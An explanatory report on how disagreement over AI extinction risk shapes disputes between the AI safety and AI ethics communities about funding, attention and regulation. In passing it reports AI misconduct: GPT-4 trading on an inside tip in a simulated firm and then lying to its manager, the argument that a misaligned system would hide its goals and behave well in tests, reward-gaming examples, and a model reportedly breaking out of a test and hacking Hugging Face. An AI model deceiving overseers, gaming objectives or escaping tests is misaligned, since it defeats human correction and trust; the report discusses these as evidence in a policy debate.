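# How disagreement about existential risk from AI shapes disputes over funding, attention and regulation

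## What the dispute is about and where it came from

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Scientists, company executives and politicians disagree widely about how large this risk is. Some think a catastrophe is quite possible within their lifetimes, while others think it is so improbable that public bodies should not plan for it. A person's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster is called their probability of catastrophe, or informally their "p(doom)". AI systems also cause present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and the exploitation of workers, which few people on any side deny.

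The dispute is about how much of the limited supply of research money, press coverage and legislative time should go to preventing human extinction from AI. People who take that risk seriously want a fair share of all three, which others, who think extinction is a remote prospect, see as a diversion from harms they can already document.

### Two research communities

Most of the argument is between two groups of researchers and campaigners. One of them, the AI safety community, is concerned mainly with catastrophic and existential risk from advanced AI. Its members spend much of their time testing whether AI models behave in ways that would be dangerous in a more powerful system. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites a well-known case from 2023 in which researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, play a share trader in a simulated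 firm. The model traded on an inside tip and then gave its manager a false account of why. Nobody lost any money, but the AI safety community worries about the same behaviour in a system that people can no longer correct.

AI ethics is the community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and present harms. One of its best-known works is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues examined the risks of building ever larger language models. They argued that such models learn the prejudices in their training text, and that fluent output leads readers to imagine a mind behind it. In this report, "fairness work" is shorthand for projects of this kind, though they cover much more than fairness in the narrow sense.

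*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers. Most of the safety papers came from a list of laboratories and individual researchers, because the field has no peer-reviewed conference. The ethics papers dealt mostly with injustice and tangible harm, while the safety papers dealt mostly with anticipating what future capabilities might do. Some contrast was to be expected, since the researchers sorted the papers by community before comparing them. The concerns that both sets shared, about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, are therefore more informative.

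Many people fit neither description, or fit both. Häggström teaches AI ethics but writes mainly about AI safety. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued for discussing extinction and present harms together. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list other groups with their own priorities, including open-source developers, security professionals and "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster.

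The labels are also misleading. Writers often call present harms "near-term" and extinction "long-term", but Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and Häggström notes that many forecasters now expect the critical breakthrough in AI in less than ten years. In AI ethics, "existential" can describe a threat to the existence of one person or community rather than of humanity, so two people can agree that AI poses "existential" risks and mean different things.

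### The spring of 2023

The groups were in tension before 2023, but that year their disagreement became a public row. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on existential risk, set it off with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They asked whether people should be willing to let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, and to risk losing control of their civilisation. The institute has counted 31,810 signatures.

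Two of those questions concern matters that AI ethics researchers had studied for years, and the first reference in the letter's notes is to the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research organisation that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, and said they had proposed as much themselves in 2021. But they objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" drowned out such proposals and drew attention from ongoing harms: exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also claimed that the letter addressed none of these harms. That is an overstatement, given the letter's question about propaganda and its demands for watermarking and legal liability, but the letter does not mention the people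 who label training data for low pay.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published on 30 May, presented a shorter and more pointed text. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems. No one from Meta's leadership signed. The center added that the world must also address the harms people already suffer from AI, but the statement itself, which spread worldwide, addressed only extinction.

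Complaints about distraction multiplied after that. In June, Nature published an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which also objected that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The complaint has hardly changed more than three years later. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that constant attention to end-of-the-world scenarios had made matters worse. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reported that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick made much the same point in November.

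Häggström began his essay expecting to find AI ethics and AI safety accusing each other of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to withdraw came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. His finding warrants some caution because he places himself nearer to AI safety, though he also names exceptions on that side.

### What "distraction" means

Calling a warning a distraction is a claim about cause and effect, and Häggström uses a simple model to show why the effect could go either way. For newspaper coverage, let S be the number of articles about AI safety, E the number about AI ethics, and T the total, so that E = T − S. If T is fixed, ten more articles about extinction mean ten fewer about bias. But T might grow because S grew. An editor who runs a story about extinction may decide that AI needs a full-time reporter, who then also writes about bias. If each extra safety article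 raises the total by k articles, including itself, the number of ethics articles changes by k − 1, so it falls if k is below one and rises if k is above one.

Crowding out happens when a rise in attention or money for one cause reduces the attention or money for another. Spillover happens when the rise increases it instead. Both terms are causal, so they are hard to apply to raw figures. Grants for fairness work might shrink in a year when safety budgets grew rapidly, but that would not be crowding out if they shrank because a foundation changed its president. Grants could also grow despite crowding out, if they would have grown faster without it.

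### Four beliefs behind one decision

Even if crowding out were proven, it would not follow that anyone had made a mistake, because sensible funders move money from small problems to large ones. Whether a particular move was sensible depends on four beliefs: how likely the catastrophe is, how soon it could come, how much the proposed intervention would reduce the risk, and what the intervention displaces. The same beliefs bear on decisions about front-page coverage and legislation.

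People in the dispute tend to press one or two points at a time. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan focused on timing in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), their response to the extinction statement, where they argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) combines timing with displacement, arguing that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers are short of resources. Price and Connelly focused on likelihood in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), where they told the editors of Nature that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

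A grant decision with invented figures shows how the beliefs combine. Ana and Ben sit on the board of a foundation with one million dollars to give. One applicant wants to develop a test for deception in AI models, and the other wants to audit software that hospitals use to decide which patients get extra care. Ana and Ben agree that the deception test would remove one-millionth of whatever extinction risk arises in the next ten years and then become obsolete. They also agree that funding the test would displace the audit, which would prevent twenty deaths.

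Ana puts the chance that AI ever causes extinction at 10 per cent and thinks half of that danger falls within the decade, so by her estimate the test could affect a 5 per cent risk. One-millionth of that, multiplied by eight billion people, is 400 lives saved in expectation, so she votes for the test. Ben puts the chance at 1 per cent and thinks only a tenth of it falls within the decade. The same calculation gives him eight lives, and he votes for the audit.

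| Whose beliefs | Chance of extinction, ever | Share of it within ten years | Expected lives saved by the test | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 10% | one half | 400 | deception test |
| Ben's | 1% | one tenth | 8 | hospital audit |
| Ben's, with Ana's timing | 1% | one half | 40 | deception test |
| Ben's, with Ana's likelihood | 10% | one tenth | 80 | deception test |

Ben would switch his vote if he accepted Ana's view of either the likelihood or the timing. He cares about extinction no less than she does and has no special preference for hospitals. The calculation counts only people alive today, and it assumes that a guessed probability can meaningfully be multiplied by eight billion. Serious critics dispute both assumptions.

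### Would agreement about the risk end the quarrel?

Bristow and colleagues write that disagreement about the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is arguably one of the root differences between the camps. They say it feeds disputes about urgency, how to allocate resources and how far those are zero-sum, which regulation is proportionate, and even whether the other side is speaking in good faith. Häggström likewise considers whether the risk is real to be perhaps more crucial than the evidence on crowding out. He writes that there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere if the danger is a ghost story, but that trying to silence AI safety is misguided if the danger is real.

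A stronger hypothesis is that the two communities' dispute over distraction would end if they agreed about the size of the risks, and that it may be impossible to settle until they do. If this is right, people who assign the same probabilities and dates to these risks should rarely argue over distraction, and people who revise their estimates should also revise their priorities.

It is most plausible at the extremes. If everybody thought extinction impossible, nobody would defend spending money to prevent it, and if everybody expected it within ten years, nobody would call the warning a distraction. It looks weaker in between. If Ana and Ben agreed on a risk of a quarter of one per cent within the decade, the deception test would save twenty lives in expectation, the same as the audit. The vote would then depend on how well the test works and what it displaces, and real boards seldom agree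 on those as closely as Ana and Ben do.

A rival explanation, from Bristow and colleagues, is that the camps hold different values, regardless of the probabilities they assign. Safety research tends to reflect a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics research prioritises people who already carry the heaviest burdens. If the twenty patients belonged to a group that hospitals had long treated badly, an egalitarian might choose the audit even when the odds favoured the test.

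Signatories of the pause letter held very different views of the danger but supported the same demand, which is a small piece of evidence that estimates of extinction risk alone do not decide what people support. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 people, mostly early signatories, to ask why they had signed. They heard from 37 and interviewed 21. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter; their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". This was a student paper without peer review, and everyone in the sample had chosen to sign, so it cannot show how opinion divides in the field at large.

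## The case for putting extinction risk first

People who take extinction risk from AI seriously argue that it should be dealt with before other problems because the loss would be vast and irreversible, society spends little on preventing it relative to what would be lost, and researchers must finish the preventive work before dangerous systems exist. Philosophers had worked out this argument a decade before the pause letter.

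### The size of the loss

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Extinction would kill everyone alive, but he argued that most of the loss would be the future people who never get to live. He assumed that humanity stays on Earth, at a population of one billion, for another billion years. With lifespans of a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives. He called the figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and software minds. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, reducing the risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) disputes this calculation step by step.

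This way of counting is typical of longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter enormously. Bostrom turned it into a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which says that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Suppose one programme would raise that probability from 90 to 91 per cent, while another would end poverty for a century without changing it. Someone following maxipok would choose the first. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, also quotes an earlier paper in which Bostrom wrote that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a certain kind of utilitarian.

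Even some longtermists think the rule is too simple. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object that it treats almost every possible future as either near-worthless or near-best. They think this century could lock in particular values, institutions and distributions of power, so humanity might survive and still have a much worse future than it could have had. If they are right, longtermists have reason to care who controls AI, a concern that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors raised in 2023. Avoiding catastrophe would then no longer be the only long-term goal worth funding, though it would not follow that auditing hospital software matters more than preventing extinction.

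### Why the work has to come first

Aircraft designers learn from crashes, but nobody would be left to investigate an extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also consider disasters short of extinction, defining a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. None has ever happened, so they have to estimate the risk from near misses, statistical models and trends in technology.

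Häggström uses two ideas from Bostrom and others to explain how AI could cause such an event. The first is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not share human values. The second is that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged. A system whose goals clashed with its developers' would therefore have reason to hide the clash, and it would behave well in tests until nobody could stop it. Häggström grants that this is not a mathematical theorem, but he thinks it has withstood more than a decade of scrutiny.

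Shulman and Thornley add examples of AI systems that did something their developers didn't intend. One program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage, but kept heading right when researchers moved the coin. These failures did no damage because people could switch the systems off or retrain them. They are good evidence that developers can misspecify a goal without noticing, but weak evidence that a later system will be powerful enough for such a mistake to be fatal.

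If a future system could prevent people from correcting it, people would need a reliable way to give it the right goals before building it. Häggström wrote in 2024 that nobody had presented a convincing plan for doing so. Competition makes this deadline harder to meet. When several companies or countries can deploy a risky system, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead, so the others' caution may not help. Forecasts of when such a system will be built are disputed. If it is far off, safety research done now may fit the wrong kind of system, like the deception test that Ana and Ben expected to become obsolete.

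The premise about spending matters because the first money spent on a problem usually achieves the most, since early researchers can take the most promising questions. Shulman and Thornley think the United States spends far too little on preventing all the catastrophes they discuss, and they mention a $20 million federal programme for AI safety research only as a promising step. But neglect alone is a poor reason to fund work on a problem, since funders may have avoided it because nobody knew how to make progress.

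### Counting only people alive today

Häggström has used the longtermist argument and still thinks it valid, but he is no longer enthusiastic about using it in public debate. It seems to him a roundabout way to persuade people, because it appeals to lives that may be lived millions of years from now when he believes everyone alive today could die within years. He also suspects that it makes the risk sound less urgent than it is.

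Shulman and Thornley object to the longtermist argument for a different reason, which is that it would demand too much of governments. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, governments ought to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for projects such as self-sustaining underground colonies, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. A democratic government that tried this would lose the support of most of its citizens. Shulman and Thornley therefore offer an argument that holds "even if future generations do not matter at all".

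Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 per cent for existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people out of fewer than nine billion, so each person would have at least a five in nine chance of dying. After allowing for Americans who will die of other causes first, Shulman and Thornley conclude that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The same calculation for AI alone gives a risk a little over half as large.

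Even someone who gives no thought to future generations has a selfish reason to want that number lower. Shulman and Thornley argue that a package of precautions against all three dangers would pass the cost-benefit tests that American agencies already use. But they call the AI estimate the most speculative of the three and give reasons to doubt that the risk is the same in every decade.

The effect of the precautions is even harder to estimate. Shulman and Thornley say the package would lower the risk over a decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point. To make this plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and to judge whether the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That may well be a low bar, as they say, but the estimate still rests on judgement rather than measurement.

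Counting only living people can also support building superintelligence despite the risk of catastrophe, a conclusion many AI safety researchers dislike. Bostrom (2026) takes this standpoint in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now alive will die anyway, and a superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, so even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting" in his models. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that the analysis leaves out important factors, including the impersonal aim of minimising existential risk. Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

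Bostrom's surgery argument is compatible with Shulman and Thornley's. Just as a patient who needs an operation wants a competent surgeon, people who accept a gamble on superintelligence have good reason to pay for research that improves the odds. But someone who expects to live another sixty years can wait for a safer system much more easily than someone who expects to live five. The present-generation argument is therefore stronger as a reason to fund safety research than as a reason to slow AI down.

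### What supporters say about fairness work

Someone can rank extinction first and still think bias is important. In a 2023 interview, CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton about Gebru, who had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. He answered that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. When the reporter for Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) asked whether he stood by this, Hinton replied that the possible replacement of humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, even though these were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

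The article took him to be more concerned about "his hypothetical than the present reality". That describes his ranking fairly but omits his call for urgent action on bias. Häggström complains that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later quoted the same sentence without its last fourteen words, about bias happening now and needing urgent attention.

Hinton's remark fits Häggström's finding that few calls to withdraw come from the safety side. Häggström adds that safety researchers almost never express annoyance to him about AI ethicists' work, only about their insistence that talk of extinction should stop. He favours the safety side himself, which may affect what colleagues tell him. It is also easier to be generous when one's own warnings get prominent coverage. And a foundation that ranks extinction first and has only one grant to give would turn down the hospital audit even if it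 had no hostility to fairness work.

### Would tiny probabilities dominate every decision?

Bostrom's arithmetic can justify strange choices. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a project with a one-in-a-hundred-trillion chance of preventing extinction saves a hundred lives in expectation. By that measure, it beats the hospital audit, which prevents twenty deaths for certain. Philosophers call this willingness to pursue tiny chances of enormous payoffs "fanaticism". In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical benefit in return. If you doubt the promise, the stranger offers more, until the expected benefit outweighs the loss of your wallet.

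People who worry about AI usually reply that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 5 per cent. It is not fanatical to take precautions against a one-in-twenty chance of death. If the risk really is several per cent, the charge of fanaticism gives society no good reason to ignore it.

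A large risk does not make every project to reduce it worth funding, though. On Ana's own figures, the deception test has only one chance in twenty million of preventing extinction, so someone who refuses to act on very small probabilities could still reject her grant. She can reasonably answer that many small projects can add up to a large reduction in risk and that a government can judge them as a package, but she has to show that they do add up.

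Counting only living people also limits how small a chance of success can justify funding the deception test. With eight billion lives at stake, the test beats the audit only if its chance of preventing extinction is better than one in 400 million, and claims about the distant future cannot lower that threshold. The fanaticism objection still fully applies to someone who thinks extinction from AI is almost impossible but would fund the test anyway because 10¹⁶ lives depend on it.

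### Have longtermists overestimated the stakes?

Thorstad argues that leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high by many orders of magnitude, even if one accepts, for the sake of argument, that a future with more good lives is a better one. His paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, was published in the journal *Ethics* in 2024.

One problem is that humanity has to survive every century. If each century carries a risk r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. Bostrom's billion years are ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need r to fall to between one and two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires people to make every century about a hundred thousand times safer,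 including centuries that nobody alive today can control.

Those later dangers also reduce the number of future lives that a precaution can be expected to save. If each century would hold v lives and the risk of extinction per century stays at r, the expected number of future lives is v(1 − r)/r. With one billion lives per century and a 20 per cent risk, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ falls to four billion, about half the number of people alive now. With a 1 per cent risk, it falls to about a hundred billion.

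The same correction matters less if humanity settles the galaxy. On Thorstad's own figures, it lowers an estimate of 10³⁶ lives in the Milky Way to 4 × 10²⁵, which is still astronomical. He replies that such estimates show how many people a region could support, not how many are likely to live there. Birth rates are falling across most of the world. In one projection he cites, they settle at 1.66 children per woman, and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born. Thorstad accepts that such projections may be wrong, and that digital minds could multiply even if humans do not.

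Thorstad's analysis implies that a high estimate of extinction risk can weaken the case for giving prevention more weight. If the danger stays high, humanity will probably die out soon after this century even if it survives until then, so preventing extinction now secures only a short future. Thorstad sees one clearly viable way to combine a high risk with astronomical stakes, the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk is high now but will soon drop and stay extremely low. He doubts this hypothesis, but someone who regards AI as the one great danger, and expects well-aligned systems to protect humanity from the rest, might believe it.

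A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, defends the older conclusion and mentions an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² people. With that many lives at stake, a defender need not be confident that the perils will end, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance that they will would leave 10⁴⁰ lives in expectation. But critics can again object that a conclusion resting on so small a chance is fanatical, even if the risk from AI this century is several per cent.

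Thorstad's objection therefore still holds when the risk is several per cent, and is stronger at 20 per cent than at 1 per cent, unless the danger soon passes. It does not affect the argument based on people alive today, because that argument does not count later centuries. Cutting the chance of extinction this decade by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million living people in expectation, whatever happens in the next century. Ana voted for the deception test because she expected it to save 400 people, not 10¹⁶, so she can accept Thorstad's objection and still vote the same way. She would have to change her vote if the test turned out to be a hundred times less effective than she thought.

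## The case for putting present harms first

People who call extinction warnings a distraction usually combine several arguments. They argue that AI systems demonstrably harm people now, while extinction is conjecture. They also think it unjust for others to decide that the people AI already harms, who are mostly poor or marginalised, can wait. They add that society can attend to only so many problems at a time, and that extinction warnings help AI companies gain influence and escape scrutiny.

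The argument about attention and part of the argument about companies fail if crowding out does not happen. The arguments from evidence and justice don't depend on it. Even if every headline about extinction led to another about bias, someone could think that documented harms should get the larger budget, or that the people who suffer them should help decide how governments spend it.

Some of these critics also take long-term risks seriously, as AlgorithmWatch says it does in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The organisation objects to focusing solely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because existing models already need urgent governance.

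### Documented harm and conjecture

A Nature editorial of June 2023 concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", whereas serious discussion of "actual risks" is (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, 2023, a critical reply). Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had drawn the same contrast a month earlier, when Hinton began warning about AI. They wrote that experts had documented AI's present risks for years and that people should not mistake science fiction for science. An article in Scientific American lists some of those risks: wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

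Extinction warnings instead depend on a chain of predictions. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, finds the same chain behind two prominent warnings from that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this chain, AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent, and has goals that lead it to kill people. The three predictions together can be no more probable than the least likely of them.

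In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) complains that journalists rarely ask for evidence. When the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, nobody seemed curious how he had reached that number. CNN did ask Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, how extinction might happen. He pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and AI models. Ball thinks anyone could have made up the rest of his account without inside knowledge.

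Price and Connelly replied that Nature's editors had ignored the consequences of being wrong. Also, nobody can document an extinction before it happens, so if governments demanded the same proof of a future catastrophe as of a wrongful arrest, they could never take precautions against anything unprecedented.

The critics have a stronger argument when they ask for evidence that a precaution would work. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues grant that predicting how a superintelligence would manipulate people might be interesting, but say it offers no concrete way to prevent the manipulation. By contrast, they say, people already know how to train staff and build software against phishing. Someone could put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent and still vote for a hospital audit over a deception test, because nobody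 can tell whether the test would help. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing against basing policy on extinction forecasts at all.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Robert Williams's arrest is an example of a documented harm. Walker (2024) describes how police handcuffed him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, kept him overnight in a crowded cell, and the next day showed him photographs of a robbery suspect. Williams held one beside his face, and it clearly showed a different man. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, told Democracy Now! that he had spent 30 hours sleeping on a cold slab.

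Williams is an identifiable victim who can testify. The cause is also clear, because the police had no witness statement or DNA match against him, only a false match from a facial recognition program. Anyone could confirm the mistake by comparing the two faces.

Buolamwini and Gebru had already found large racial and gender gaps in the accuracy of commercial face software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. The study could not show how often police searches fail, because finding a suspect in a database is a different task from guessing gender.

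Remedies were available too. Buolamwini told Syed (2023), in the interview *'Unmasking AI' and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, that all the American companies she and her colleagues had audited had stepped back, to varying degrees, from selling facial recognition to the police. According to an article in Prospect, more than 20 American cities and states have banned or restricted police use of it, though some have since relaxed their rules. Williams sued Detroit, which settled in 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match.

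That agreement came too late for Porcha Woodruff, whom the same police department arrested on another false match three years after arresting Williams. She was eight months pregnant and had contractions in the holding cell. Her case is a strong reason to treat present harms as urgent, because the police already knew what had gone wrong in Williams's case and could have prevented her arrest at little expense.

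These arrests show that the harm is real but not how common it is. Buolamwini named five people to Syed and suspected there were others who would never make headlines. The detectives share the blame with the software, since they could have compared the faces before they made the arrest.

AI ethics researchers also worry about harms that nobody has documented. Buolamwini told Syed that she was haunted by four-legged robots carrying guns, and asked what would happen if they used facial recognition and mistook civilians for combatants. Her question is sensible, but answering it requires reasoning from present technology to a future danger, as safety researchers do. The evidence argument therefore favours work on documented harms, which is only part of AI ethics.

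### Whose claims can wait

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, made the justice argument in May 2023 in reply to Hinton's remark that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said that AI's present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in precarious jobs. She took Hinton's remark to mean that those harms were not existential to him. She added that women, particularly women of colour, had raised the earliest and most specific concerns about AI and had been easy to ignore.

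In another interview, quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker argues that if society waits for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world", it implicitly treats threats to everyone else as unimportant until then. Buolamwini rejects the usual meaning of existential risk for similar reasons. She told Strickland, in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, that the "x-risk" she worries about is being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She includes the slow deaths of people who cannot get adequate health care or housing.

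On one reading, the justice argument is that society should give extra weight to people who are already badly off. That alone would not persuade Ana to fund the hospital audit. She expects the deception test to save 400 lives and the audit to save twenty. Extinction would kill poor people too, so if more than one in twenty of the world's people are as badly off as the hospital's patients, more than twenty of those 400 lives belong to people with an equally strong claim, and Ana would choose the test however much extra weight she gave the worst off. Ben would choose the audit on his figures without any extra weight. Their disagreement therefore depends more on their estimates of the risk than on their concern for the disadvantaged.

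But justice also includes what people owe to those they have wronged. The Detroit police owed Williams an apology and compensation, whether or not the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere. A government that runs a discriminatory system has a duty to stop, and a larger danger that somebody else might cause does not excuse it. This version of the argument applies most strongly to the institutions responsible for a harm. It gives a private foundation less reason to choose the audit, since it has wronged nobody.

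The dispute is also about who decides. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who worked with Buolamwini on the company audits, attended the AI Insight Forum that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, convened in September 2023 to discuss American AI laws. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's *An inside look at Congress's first AI regulation forum* (2023), she found that the chief executives of large technology companies were heavily represented and exaggerated what AI could do, and she wanted to hear more from people outside the companies. *Democratising Risk* similarly urges scholars of existential risk to diversify their assumptions and "democratise" the field's judgement.

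People can support that demand however likely they think extinction is. But meeting it would not guarantee that present harms come first, because a representative group of citizens might decide that extinction deserves more attention than it gets now.

### Limited attention

Richards, a computer scientist at McGill University, wrote the Noema essay with two other Montreal academics and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They describe how a warning about extinction could harm people even if everyone who issues it is sincere.

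Critics who put present harms first argue that attention and resources are limited. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only some of the possible risks, and funders have to choose priorities. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to gather around a few subjects. Extinction is so severe in theory that it can dominate the discussion even if it is very unlikely. These critics therefore argue that making it a "global priority" would divert effort from workers' welfare, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decision-making. In the terms of Häggström's model, they assume that each extra article about AI safety raises the total number of articles by less than one.

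Richards and colleagues also think that rules designed for a future superintelligence could obstruct rules that people need now. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly might help prevent an autonomous system from spreading beyond human control, but it might also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. This problem can arise even when there is enough attention for both aims, because the same law would advance one and set back the other.

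The most distinctive part of their argument is the claim that prioritising extinction may impair work on known risks, but prioritising known risks does not impair work on preventing extinction, because every route to extinction passes through "checkpoints" where people can intervene. An AI system would need automated mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping before it could do without humans. To kill everyone directly, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. If it relied on human helpers, it would have to manipulate them, so better defences against manipulation by today's systems would also make extinction less likely.

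But a checkpoint helps only if people recognise the danger and agree to stop. The system could hide the danger by deceiving them, and competition between companies or countries could prevent an agreement. Richards and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence would preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and materials. By their own account, that dependence would end once the economy was fully automated.

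The asymmetry is also weaker than they suggest. They concede that some research on existential risk would bring benefits soon, including work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended. Work on either problem can therefore help with the other. They accept existential risk research but rank it below climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and below AI's present harms. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether extinction warnings draw attention away from those harms.

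### Do extinction warnings serve AI companies?

Bristow and colleagues list several ways in which a company could benefit from warning that its product might kill everyone. The warning makes the technology sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It can persuade politicians that only the companies understand the danger, and it can lead to rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. It can also draw attention away from questions about copyright and surveillance. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, made the last point about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the institute's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, she said that people like him "position accountability right out into the future".

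If companies use extinction warnings in this way, they should welcome rules for hypothetical systems and resist rules for the products they already sell. Altman's behaviour in the spring of 2023 fits this pattern. He asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI models, and later signed the extinction statement. Between the two, as Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* points out, he suggested that new European rules might force OpenAI to leave Europe, a threat he soon withdrew. Those rules covered present matters such as copyright, privacy and AI in policing. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) adds that many researchers who warn about the distant future are continuing their own work on AI.

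This evidence would be more convincing if a company's behaviour could count against it. Tech Policy Press complains that nobody can disprove a threat that has not materialised yet. A critic's claim is also impossible to disprove if she calls a company selfish both for opposing regulation and for requesting it. A fairer test is whether the company supports binding rules that would cost it more than its rivals or restrict what it sells today. Altman's licensing proposal fails that test, but it is only one proposal by one executive.

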